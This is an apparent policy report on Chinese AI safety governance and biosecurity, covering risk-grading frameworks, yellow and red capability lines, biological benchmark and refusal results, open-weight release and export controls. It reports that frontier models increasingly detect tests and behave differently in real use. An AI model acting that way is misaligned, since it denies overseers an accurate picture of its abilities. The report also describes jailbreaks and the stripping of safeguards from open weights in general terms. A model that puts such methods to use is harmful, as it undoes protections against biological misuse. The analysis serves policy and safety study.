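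The state security minister, Chen Yixin, set out six risks from AI, none of them biological, in an article published on 13 September. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026), they concern political security, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, social governance and warfare.

After version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre told CNR that China lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safeguards (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Safeguard tests could include biology, since safeguards are partly meant to make a model refuse dangerous questions. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR that companies' own assessments should be combined with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. As reported,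 neither official mentioned testing models' biological abilities.

### The five grades of risk

Version 2.0 introduced five grades, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the grade:

- the setting in which people use the AI
- how intelligent the system is
- how widely people use it

SESEC's account shows that the five-grade scale dates from 2025, although OhmyNews lists it among the additions in version 3.0. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and, according to CNR, puts more emphasis on matching safety measures to the grade.

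The three factors do not determine which grade a pathogen-related use receives. Based on the setting alone, AI used to alter a dangerous virus would probably belong in one of the top two grades, because the work is hazardous and an accident could spread across borders. But a virus-design model could score low on the other two factors, since it may have only a few dozen users and may do one narrow calculation without planning or acting on its own. If officials averaged the three factors, the model could score lower than a popular shopping assistant.

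Scale and intelligence are sensible measures for online services, where harm usually grows with the number of users and with how much the AI can do by itself. In biology, one user may be enough to cause serious harm. A sector regulator could address this by letting a hazardous setting alone determine the risk grade, and Sheehan and Singer say that version 2.0 calls on such regulators to adapt the grading system to their fields. No Chinese ministry seems to have published a version for biological research.

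The framework's grades also measure something different from the Biosecurity Law's three risk grades, which apply to biotechnology research, and from the yellow and red lines that other Chinese groups propose for a model's dangerous abilities. A project could be low risk under the Biosecurity Law because its scientists work with harmless cells, but still use a model whose other possible uses warrant a high grade under the framework.

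### Do frameworks become binding rules?

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States has done with a comparable NIST guide. OhmyNews describes a fixed order in which the framework leads to national standards, then to rules for each industry, which companies then apply.

| Item in the framework | What had followed by late 2026 |
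|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made content (1.0) | Binding measures and a mandatory standard, in force since September 2025 |
| Emotional dependence on human-like AI (2.0) | Binding CAC measures on companion chatbots |
| Grading of AI risks (2.0) | A national standard in preparation |
| Control of AI agents (2.0 and 3.0) | A government policy in May 2026 and a mandatory standard in preparation |
| Registration of systems above an ability threshold (1.0) | No binding rule |
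| Keeping weapons data out of training (1.0 and 2.0) | No binding rule |
| Tracing final uses to prevent weapons (1.0) | No binding rule |

Sheehan and Singer use labelling as their example, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the CAC had largely decided on it before the framework came out. The CAC published its draft labelling measures five days after version 1.0, so officials must have been writing both at once. China had also required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023.

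The case of companion chatbots supports the claim better. Version 2.0 listed emotional dependence as a risk in September 2025, the CAC proposed measures that December, and they took effect in 2026. But the framework may only have reflected what officials were already planning.

For agents, the order was partly reversed. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry identified "operational loss of control" as a risk in May 2026, four months before version 3.0 added its appendix on agents. China has also started to draft a mandatory standard on agent safety, which would be a much stronger step than a framework. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

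The items that have become or are becoming rules mostly concern consumer services that the CAC already supervises, or agents that several powerful bodies want to control. The three items without a binding rule would require officials to examine what a model can do or what its users make with it. Advice on weapons data has been in the framework since 2024, longer than the advice on emotional dependence, so time alone does not explain why some items became binding and others did not. For AI in biology, the framework has so far been a poor guide to what will become binding.

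The reason may be that, as Sheehan and Singer note, control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was using annual updates of the framework to keep its influence while it held back from new binding rules. The companion chatbot measures and the planned agent standard have since weakened that argument for services, but it still fits biology.

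### Standards and guidelines in preparation

In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write the standard on grading. Its visible work in 2026 has concentrated on agents and on how organisations use AI. China issued a technical document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, before version 3.0, according to OhmyNews.

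TC260's draft practice guide of January 2026 sets out general principles for using AI safely. Its named drafters include centres from the health commission, the education ministry and the emergency management ministry, along with banks and technology companies. The health commission centre deals with statistics and information systems, and the named drafters include no biosafety laboratory. The guide is non-binding, as are the committee's May 2026 guidelines on AI ethics and safety, which were not written for biological design tools.

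TC260 does not appear to have published a draft standard on testing AI models for biological risk, but industry could still write one. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CNR that trade bodies could bring AI users and security firms together to write group standards, which might later become industry or national standards. A group writing a standard for biology would need DNA suppliers and microbiologists as well as software companies.

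### The Cybersecurity Law and the draft AI laws

The National People's Congress Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this article, Article 20, the state is to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision.

The Cybersecurity Law article is about what the state does, so it gives companies no new duties and sets no penalty for ignoring the framework. It may matter more to the CAC, which could cite the words on assessment and supervision as its legal basis for making some of the framework binding. But the law is about networks and information, which makes it an awkward basis for rules on a protein model that a laboratory runs on its own computers.

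A dedicated AI law would be a clearer basis for regulation. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped the specific reference in 2025. No official draft has been published, but two proposals by scholars give some idea of what such a law might contain.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law that would require developers to get a licence for kinds of AI on a "negative list". Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and her colleagues proposed extra duties for "critical AI", a category defined partly by a system's use and partly by its scale. The negative list would suit biology better, because officials could add pathogen-design tools to it even if the tools had few users, though the team did not write this use into the list.

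The model law would also reduce or remove liability for people who release free, open-source AI if they meet certain conditions, such as explaining its risks. This would encourage the openness that Chinese developers value. A legislature that adopted both ideas would have to decide whether this protection still applied to a listed biological model.

### The Shanghai company under version 3.0

The framework covers research and development as well as services, so its advice applies to the Shanghai company from the first day of training. The generative AI measures do not apply during training because the public cannot use the model then. The framework does not require the company to register or report anything.

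Several of the data risks in version 3.0 apply to the project. Developers may fail to record where training data came from or to ensure that the source was lawful, which matters for the patients' sequences. Attackers may tamper with training data, and much of the company's data comes from databases that scientists around the world contribute to. Models also store sensitive information in their parameters, and TC260 warns that it may leak if the developer has not made the model "forget" it. The company's model could leak a patient's gene sequence this way.

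The company could also create a risk by training the next version of its model on designs from the current one. According to TC260, poor-quality synthetic data can make errors accumulate and performance fall, and someone may be able to work out the original data from it. Laboratory tests would catch many of the errors, because a protein that does not fold will not bind to its target, but they would not detect a leak of patient data.

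Suppose the company also lets an AI agent choose proteins and send orders to the DNA supplier. According to OhmyNews's description of the appendix on agents, the company should give the agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve high-risk operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when it is retired. If the company treated every DNA order as high risk, one of its scientists would check the sequences before each order was sent. The company could instead decide that its orders were routine and let the agent send them without approval, especially if approval slowed repeated rounds of design and testing.

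The framework is most useful to the company when it prepares to release the weights. Version 3.0 warns that others may remove the model's safeguards and that the company will not be able to fix copies already downloaded. Even if the company had followed the earlier advice to remove data on dangerous viruses and toxins, someone who downloaded the model could add the data back. These are reasons to consider limiting access to the weights, but the company may still publish them.

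The model is harder to grade after release than before. While only the company uses it, it is a specialised tool with a few users, all working on a medicine, and the three factors would probably place it in one of the lower grades. The standard that TC260 is preparing is for grading AI applications, and a published model has no single application. One person may use it to design an enzyme for washing powder while another tries to change a toxin, and the company would have no way to grade such uses.

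## Risk thresholds and biological testing of AI models

TC260's framework grades AI by its setting, users and intelligence. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI instead consider how much a model could help someone cause a disaster. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2025, sets two thresholds for each of several dangers, including biological attack. It covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It is guidance that neither organisation can make developers follow.

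### Yellow lines and red lines

Some Chinese scientists supported a biological red line before the framework existed. In a statement reported in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, Chinese and Western researchers said that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or to violate the biological weapons convention. The group included Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists. To apply this principle, developers need some warning that a model is approaching the limit.

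In the framework, a red line is an outcome that its drafters consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning, in the form of a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome. The laboratory's first risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), builds each scenario from three elements:

- the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and under what controls
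- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause the harm
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible

In biology, the laboratory worries about models that make it technically easier to develop a complex biological weapon, for instance by finding the mistake in a failed experiment. Neither line is a test score, so beating experts on a written test is evidence about only the third element. Evaluators still have to judge who could use the model and what would stop them.

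The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones, each with its own response. Some responses, such as checking who the users are and filtering what they ask, depend on the developer still controlling the model. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the lines from version 2.0 of the main framework but changes what a developer should do in each zone.

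| Zone | If the developer keeps control of the model | If the developer wants to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine use with continuous monitoring | Full release, provided that the risk stays acceptable even for copies that others have altered for harmful ends |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers, or access through the developer's own servers |
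| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspend release; if the weights are already public, other organisations must limit the damage |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because anyone can download it, whereas the provider of a closed model can refuse suspicious customers. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources like those of a model developer. The last two can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download. A model developer should therefore judge its model by the most that a capable team could get it to do.

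They add a fourth element, societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand the harm. One of their examples is a legal duty on suppliers to screen DNA orders. China has no such duty, so by the framework's reasoning a Chinese developer should currently accept less biological risk than it could if suppliers had to screen.

### The laboratory's first results

The laboratory's 2025 analysis covered 18 models available by 10 July that year. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Thirteen of the 18 had open weights.

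The analysis included two kinds of biological test. The first tested whether a model could troubleshoot laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The second assessed what a model knew about biological hazards, how well it reasoned about them, and whether it refused inappropriate requests for that knowledge.

No model crossed a red line in any area. For cyberattacks, the laboratory concluded that no model had crossed the yellow line either. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

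It is unclear how a developer should respond to such a result. A cautious developer would apply yellow-zone controls until someone showed that they were unnecessary, but another could argue that nobody had placed its model in that zone. Controlled deployment is no longer possible for the 13 open-weight models because their weights have already been released.

The laboratory's next major update was version 1.5, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026. Its abstract lists five risks that the report assesses, and biology is not among them. The laboratory later examined biological safeguards in a red-team study called Intern-BioBreaker, which CISS discussed in its August podcast as a reason to look beyond whether a model refuses. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the frontier risk tests that a second Chinese evaluator, the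 Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, released in February 2026.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Each of the laboratory's analyses covers a single point in time, whereas the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which Concordia AI launched in 2025, follows models over time. Concordia AI calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It compares models from 15 developers in China and abroad on risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score, for what it can do, and a safety score, for how well its safeguards work. A Risk Index tracks overall danger, which is greatest when a capable model has weak safeguards.

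Concordia AI summarised the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The highest biological Risk Index had risen 38% in a year. The first three tests below measure ability, and the last two measure how often models refuse harmful requests.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts |
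| LAB-Bench, cloning scenarios | Working out experiments that copy and join DNA | Two models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 71.5 against 79 for humans |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests; 35% refused fewer than half |
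| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests; 35% refused fewer than 20% |

The models that Concordia AI named as beating or approaching the experts were all American. But OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had a low Risk Index throughout, because strong safeguards offset their capabilities. They were also the only families that consistently resisted "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Among the Chinese families, the index in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, while the biological index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply.

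Open-weight and closed models scored about the same overall, but open-weight models scored "notably lower" in biology. It is unclear from the summary whether this means lower ability, weaker safeguards or both. Lower ability would be reassuring, while weaker safeguards would matter less than they seem to, because users can remove safeguards from open-weight models anyway.

The platform's 2026 results were mixed. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform came out on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and Concordia AI then announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true because a model can refuse more often and still become more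 dangerous if its abilities grow faster than its safeguards improve.

The July finding is a warning about the trend across the platform's risks. It does not establish that any model crossed the biological red line, which depends on a whole scenario rather than an index. The rise is much larger than the 38% of the year before, but its size is hard to interpret because a new version of the platform may use different measurements as well as test newer models.

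### What the tests miss

Written tests may overstate the danger. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND research institute analysed conversations from a 2025 laboratory study in which beginners attempted biological tasks with the help of chatbots. The chatbots frequently gave wrong advice. A model can apparently spot a planted error in a protocol better than an expert can and still mislead a beginner whose experiment is failing for undocumented reasons. Researchers had tended to blame the beginners' difficulties on their lack of hands-on skill, but the bad advice was an obstacle too. The result is therefore less reassuring about the future, because AI developers can improve a model's advice much faster than a beginner can acquire a technician's skill.

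The same tests can also understate the danger. Tse and colleagues point out that asking a model questions reveals only its minimum capability, because a skilled team could draw out more by training it further. They want developers to try such training on their own models before release and to give auditors full access to the weights. They add that frontier models increasingly detect tests and behave differently in real use.

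SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that specialists could define in advance what a dangerous cyber ability would look like, but that biological ability is harder to observe and measure. A tester can let a model attack a copy of a computer network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen. Evaluators therefore have to infer the danger from smaller, safer tasks.

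Question-and-answer tests do not work on most biological design tools. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed such tools directly. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of 57 advanced tools "Red", the level of high concern. Several of these had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. They rated another 15 "Amber", meaning the tools should be assessed case by case. Neither the Shanghai laboratory nor Concordia AI appears to have published a comparable rating for Chinese design tools.

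### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies have made general promises about safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, under which each signatory is expected to publish its own thresholds for intolerable risk. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which include a promise to test their models for safety.

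Few of these promises have led to published thresholds. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies in which developers state what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found twelve developers with such policies, none of them Chinese. The July 2026 grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from an American advocacy group, were also poor:

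| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F |

Mistral's grades show that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies. Grades based largely on public documents also give no credit for tests that companies don't publish. But outsiders cannot rely on unpublished tests, and Chinese organizations outside the companies do much of the biological testing that is public.

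The November 2026 framework for open-weight models goes further than the earlier commitments because Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, helped to write it. But it recommends practices to the whole industry and does not commit Z.ai to a particular decision about its next model. Shared thresholds would still be useful. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed one, and that the differences could start a race to the bottom. If several Chinese developers adopted the laboratory's thresholds, outsiders could at least compare the developers.

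The clearest change in practice is staged release. Z.ai cited dual-use risks when it released GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, including through its own servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote this account with Concordia AI, so it is not independent evidence that the evaluations were thorough. The use of security partners also suggests that cyberattacks were the main worry. Moonshot AI had a similar focus, according to Concordia AI's October newsletter, and was curbing the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi models.

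There is little public sign of equivalent practice for protein and genome models. Excluding hazardous data from training, as TC260 recommends, may be the most promising safeguard for them. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without hazardous material were far more resistant to later attempts to train it back in than models patched afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Those studies mostly concern language models, and the protection may be weaker in protein models, which are usually much smaller and cheaper to train.

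### The dispute over open weights

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) calls the largest open-weight model so far. The next day President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the pace of AI. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) argues that openness has so far suited both the industry and the government but that limits may now be necessary.

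Supporters of open release have good arguments besides the outside scrutiny that TC260 values. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere, an advantage under China's rules on genetic information. Poorer countries and smaller companies can build on work they could not afford to do themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that China has a national interest in open release, since people around the world now use Chinese models in their work and may think better of China as a result.

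Opponents of open release say that it is irreversible and that the developer can no longer see how people use the model. Safety training offers little protection afterwards. Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful examples can undo it, and that researchers have used as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat advanced methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes American concern after GLM-5.2 appeared to match leading closed models at working independently.

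Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. Withholding a new model achieves little if its abilities are already cheaply available elsewhere. This test is fair for one release, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it has a flaw over a long series, because each model may add only a little risk to the one before while the total grows large. They ask developers to review the cumulative trend as well, but no single company is responsible for the total.

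The argument that open models also help defenders is weaker in biology than in computer security. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model can fix it in days and send the fix to every user. Vaccines and drugs take much longer to develop, make and distribute, and SecureBio describes biological risk as favouring the attacker. Open design tools do help scientists develop vaccines, so restricting them harms health as well as causing inconvenience. But scientists could often get the same benefits from a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can see who is using it.

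Neither side's case requires the same rule for every model. Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest checks for releases that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. That is reasonable for chatbots, but ranking specialised biological models by general ability would be misleading, because a small model with little general ability might still be the best available at one dangerous task.

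### Who could enforce the thresholds

The Shanghai laboratory can test a model and publish the result, and Concordia AI can embarrass a developer whose safeguards are weak, but neither can delay a release. No binding Chinese rule appears to refer to the yellow and red lines. The CAC could add biological tests to the assessment that public AI services must pass, but this might not cover a company that publishes weights without running a service. Ministries could also list a class of models under the Biosecurity Law, and export licensing is another possible control.

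Tech Policy Press infers from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see it as an unacceptable risk. That is probably right, since the government has shown in other fields that it can stop companies. But this doesn't mean officials judged the biological risk to be low. They may have weighed it against the benefits for industry and diplomacy, or may not have assessed it at all. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) caution in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support for open-weight models may not continue.

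### What the Shanghai company should check before release

The thresholds do not formally cover the Shanghai company's protein model, because the framework and its companion are for general-purpose models. The company could still use the same reasoning before it publishes the weights.

It would first describe who might use the model. After release, anyone could use it, with no controls. Tse and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the largest open-weight models are expensive to run, which limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. That limit does not apply to a protein model that runs on a single good computer.

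The company would then measure what a capable team could get the model to do. Testing it only on the disease it was built for would not show this, so specialists would have to assess, under controlled conditions, whether further training could make it useful for designing toxins. RAND plans a calculator that would give developers of biological tools a risk rating and suggested safeguards based on a model's features and release plans. It would help a small company without a biosecurity expert, though RAND says that it will not certify a model as safe.

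The next step is to compare the company's model with those already public, such as RFdiffusion3, which scientists can download today. If the company's model is better only on a single disease, publishing it probably adds little risk, and the green zone is a defensible answer. If it is clearly better at designing proteins that bind to many kinds of human cells, the comparison is less reassuring.

After a yellow result, the company could put the model on its own website and check who its users are, give the weights to university teams under an agreement, or publish a version trained on less data. With any of these options, it would lose some of the reputation and outside improvements that it hopes to gain. After a red result, it would keep the weights private. In every case the company would choose the tests, interpret the results and assign the zone itself, and no rule would require it to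 disclose its findings.

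## Export controls on biological items, technology and AI

Export law is one of the few parts of the Chinese system that could stop the Shanghai company from publishing its model. China requires licences to send certain dangerous goods and know-how abroad, and in October 2026 two ministries proposed adding advanced AI to these controls. The existing list of dual-use items is meant mainly to keep weapons materials from buyers who might misuse them, while a separate catalogue of technologies also serves to keep valuable know-how in China.

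### From the 2002 regulation to a single list

In October 2002 the State Council issued a regulation, effective that December, on exports of dual-use biological agents and related equipment and technology. It gave China, a member of the Biological Weapons Convention since 1984, a way to stop its companies from supplying a foreign weapons programme.

An attached list set out the controlled microbes, toxins and genetic material, along with equipment such as fermenters and freeze dryers. Exporters had to register with the trade ministry and obtain licences for listed items. Foreign buyers had to promise not to use the items for biological weapons, and not to change their declared use or pass them on without the Chinese government's consent. A catch-all clause also barred exporters from sending unlisted items if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use them directly for biological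 weapons.

The Export Control Law, which the legislature passed on the same day as the Biosecurity Law, took effect on 1 December 2020. It put controls on biological, chemical, nuclear, missile and military items under one statute and widened the catch-all control on unlisted items. Under Article 12, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has been told by officials that the item might endanger national security, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism. The law also treats a transfer to a foreigner inside China as an export. Exporting a controlled item without a licence carries a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or five to ten times the value of the deal if the deal is worth at least 500,000 yuan.

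The 2002 regulation stayed in force for four more years, until a State Council regulation on dual-use items replaced the older rules on 1 December 2024. The government's 2021 licensing catalogue still cited the 2002 regulation as a legal basis, while the 2026 edition cites the Export Control Law and the 2024 regulation. The 2024 regulation still requires licences and end-user promises. It also lets the commerce ministry put foreign buyers who refuse checks on a watch list, which makes selling to them harder.

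The commerce ministry's unified control list, which accompanies the 2024 regulation, merges the lists from the older rules with more than ten separate announcements. It sorts items into ten industries and five types. One type is software, so the list could include biological design tools, but it does not appear to.

### The catalogue of banned and restricted technologies

The commerce and science ministries jointly keep the catalogue, which is based on the Foreign Trade Law and a 2001 State Council regulation. Companies may not export technologies in its prohibited part. To export a technology in the restricted part, a company must obtain a letter of intent before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, then apply for a licence after signing the contract. Under the 2023 edition, dual-use technology goes through the export control system instead.

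That edition gives four grounds for a ban: national security and the public interest or morality; the protection of health, animals, plants and the environment; other Chinese laws; and treaties. Keeping an industrial lead is not among them, so a ban with that aim has to rest on a broad reading of security or the public interest.

The catalogue covered biology long before it covered AI. Yicai's *细胞基因治疗和小核酸药迎出口新规* (2026) reports that in 2008 it already covered the processing of Chinese medicinal herbs and the production of synthetic and biotechnological drugs. The 2020 revision removed bans on exporting methods for making caffeine, vitamin B2 and other synthetic drugs, but tightened control of crop genetic resources. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the revision also added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened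 to ban TikTok unless an American company bought it.

In December 2022, the ministries proposed cutting the catalogue to 139 entries by deleting 32 and adding seven. The final version of December 2023 nevertheless included a new ban on exporting "cell cloning and gene editing technologies for human use". The title is broad enough to cover treatments for adult patients as well as edited embryos, but the technical notes under each entry determine what it controls. An AI model that proposes edits may not count as a gene editing technology under the ban.

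Yicai's list of biomedical entries includes none for synthetic biology as such. The July 2025 changes concerned batteries, metals and building techniques.

### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Under the proposal, companies could not export 14 of these technologies and would need a licence to export the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, still described the rules as a draft that month.

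One part of the announcement applied immediately. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, and this includes exports already under way. They must register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license it for use abroad
- come under a foreign owner or controller, if they own the technology
- do anything else that the commerce ministry specifies

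Registration gives the ministry information about a deal, but the deal does not need the ministry's approval. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for interim registration in earlier revisions and suggests that the ministry wants better data before deciding what to license.

The AI entries include a ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code with a high success rate. Exporters would also need a licence for the weights, source code or training methods of any large model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 calculations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, use, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the size threshold since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, and none above the computing threshold.

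Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, lists two further entries based on training data. Companies could not export models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and would need a licence to export models trained on "important data", unless that data made up less than 0.1% of the training data or was already lawfully public. According to the Straits Times, the important-data test applies together with the size threshold, whereas Colville treats it as separate. The difference matters a great deal in biology, where models are small but may be trained on sensitive data.

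### Biological design tools under the draft

None of the reported AI entries names biological design tools. The largest known protein models have around 100 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size threshold, and their developers used far less computing power than the draft's limit. It is less clear whether protein models could meet the ranking test. ChinaTalk notes that a model could qualify by reaching the top ten on a single measure, and "specialised abilities" might include predicting protein structures. But the entry is for large models, and a company could argue that its protein model is not one.

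The entries on training data are more likely to matter. Chinese data law does not settle whether a model trained on sensitive genomes is itself sensitive. If Colville's reading is right, the draft would settle this for exports by restricting models because of their training data.

The biomedical part includes one entry directly about dangerous organisms, which would ban the export of technology for certain genetic changes to pathogens and for "directed gain-of-function passages", according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Passaging means growing a microbe through many generations, here to give it new abilities. A file that sets out how to make one of the listed changes could well count as such technology, even if a model wrote it. It is less clear whether the model itself would count, since it can produce many designs, most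 of them unrelated to pathogens.

The draft therefore bans exports of AI that writes harmful software, but has no entry for AI that designs harmful organisms. This may be because the cyber danger is already visible. Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, as saying in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do harm.

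### Why open-weight release can continue

In Concordia AI's newsletter of 29 October 2026, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad described the new controls as "not the end of open weight". The ministries' terms support that view. The controls don't cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. In its published answers, the commerce ministry promised an automatic licence for restricted AI that a company wants to open-source, so in most cases the company could export as soon as it reported. Foreign customers could also use a restricted model through an app or the developer's servers without a licence, but installing the full model on their computers would count as an export.

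The public-domain exemption is more useful to those who reuse a model than to the company that first publishes it, which would still need the automatic licence. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system that makes AI models run more efficiently, and Colville thinks the new rules might have covered it.

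Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, expects open release to continue but doubts that "automatic" licences will be instant. China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, and those for imported goods usually take ten working days. He also thinks researchers who are used to publishing without permission will lose some freedom, because the ministries could later use the licence to delay or block a release. The Indian Express article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* likewise argues that almost nothing changes for exporters now, but that the government gains the means to slow or stop them.

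Some companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed ban. The link is plausible, but Alibaba may also want to sell access, and Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft.

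### Misuse and industrial advantage

These controls have two different aims. One is to keep dangerous items from people who would misuse them, and the other is to keep valuable technology, and the income from it, in China. Officials and analysts often obscure this difference by describing all the controls as matters of national security. The exceptions to each rule are better evidence of its aim than the official explanation.

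| Rule | Exceptions or conditions | Aim they point to |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use list and catch-all | The buyer must promise not to misuse the item | Preventing misuse |
| Proposed ban on pathogen technology | The exceptions for drug platforms and products do not apply | Preventing misuse |
| Proposed ban on exporting cell, gene and siRNA therapy platforms | Covers sale of ownership; licensing and contract work remain free | Keeping technology in China |
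| Proposed licence for finding new drug targets | Automatic if the company only licenses the technology abroad | Keeping technology in China |
| Proposed ban on AI that writes malicious code | Technology already in the public domain | Preventing misuse |
| Proposed licence for leading AI models | Automatic for open release; none for use through the developer's servers | Mixed |

A company can use each platform in the table to develop many therapies. An siRNA platform, for example, is used to develop drugs that switch off a gene with short pieces of RNA. Kang Zisheng, an investment banker quoted by Yicai, compares the platform to a hen and each drug to an egg. Banning only the sale of a platform makes sense if the aim is to keep future products under Chinese ownership. A ministry worried about misuse would control licences too, because a foreign company that licenses a platform learns to use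 it much as a buyer would. Zhu Haidan of the consultancy Frost & Sullivan told Yicai that the pathogen entry is about the spread of high-risk technology, while the platform entries protect industry.

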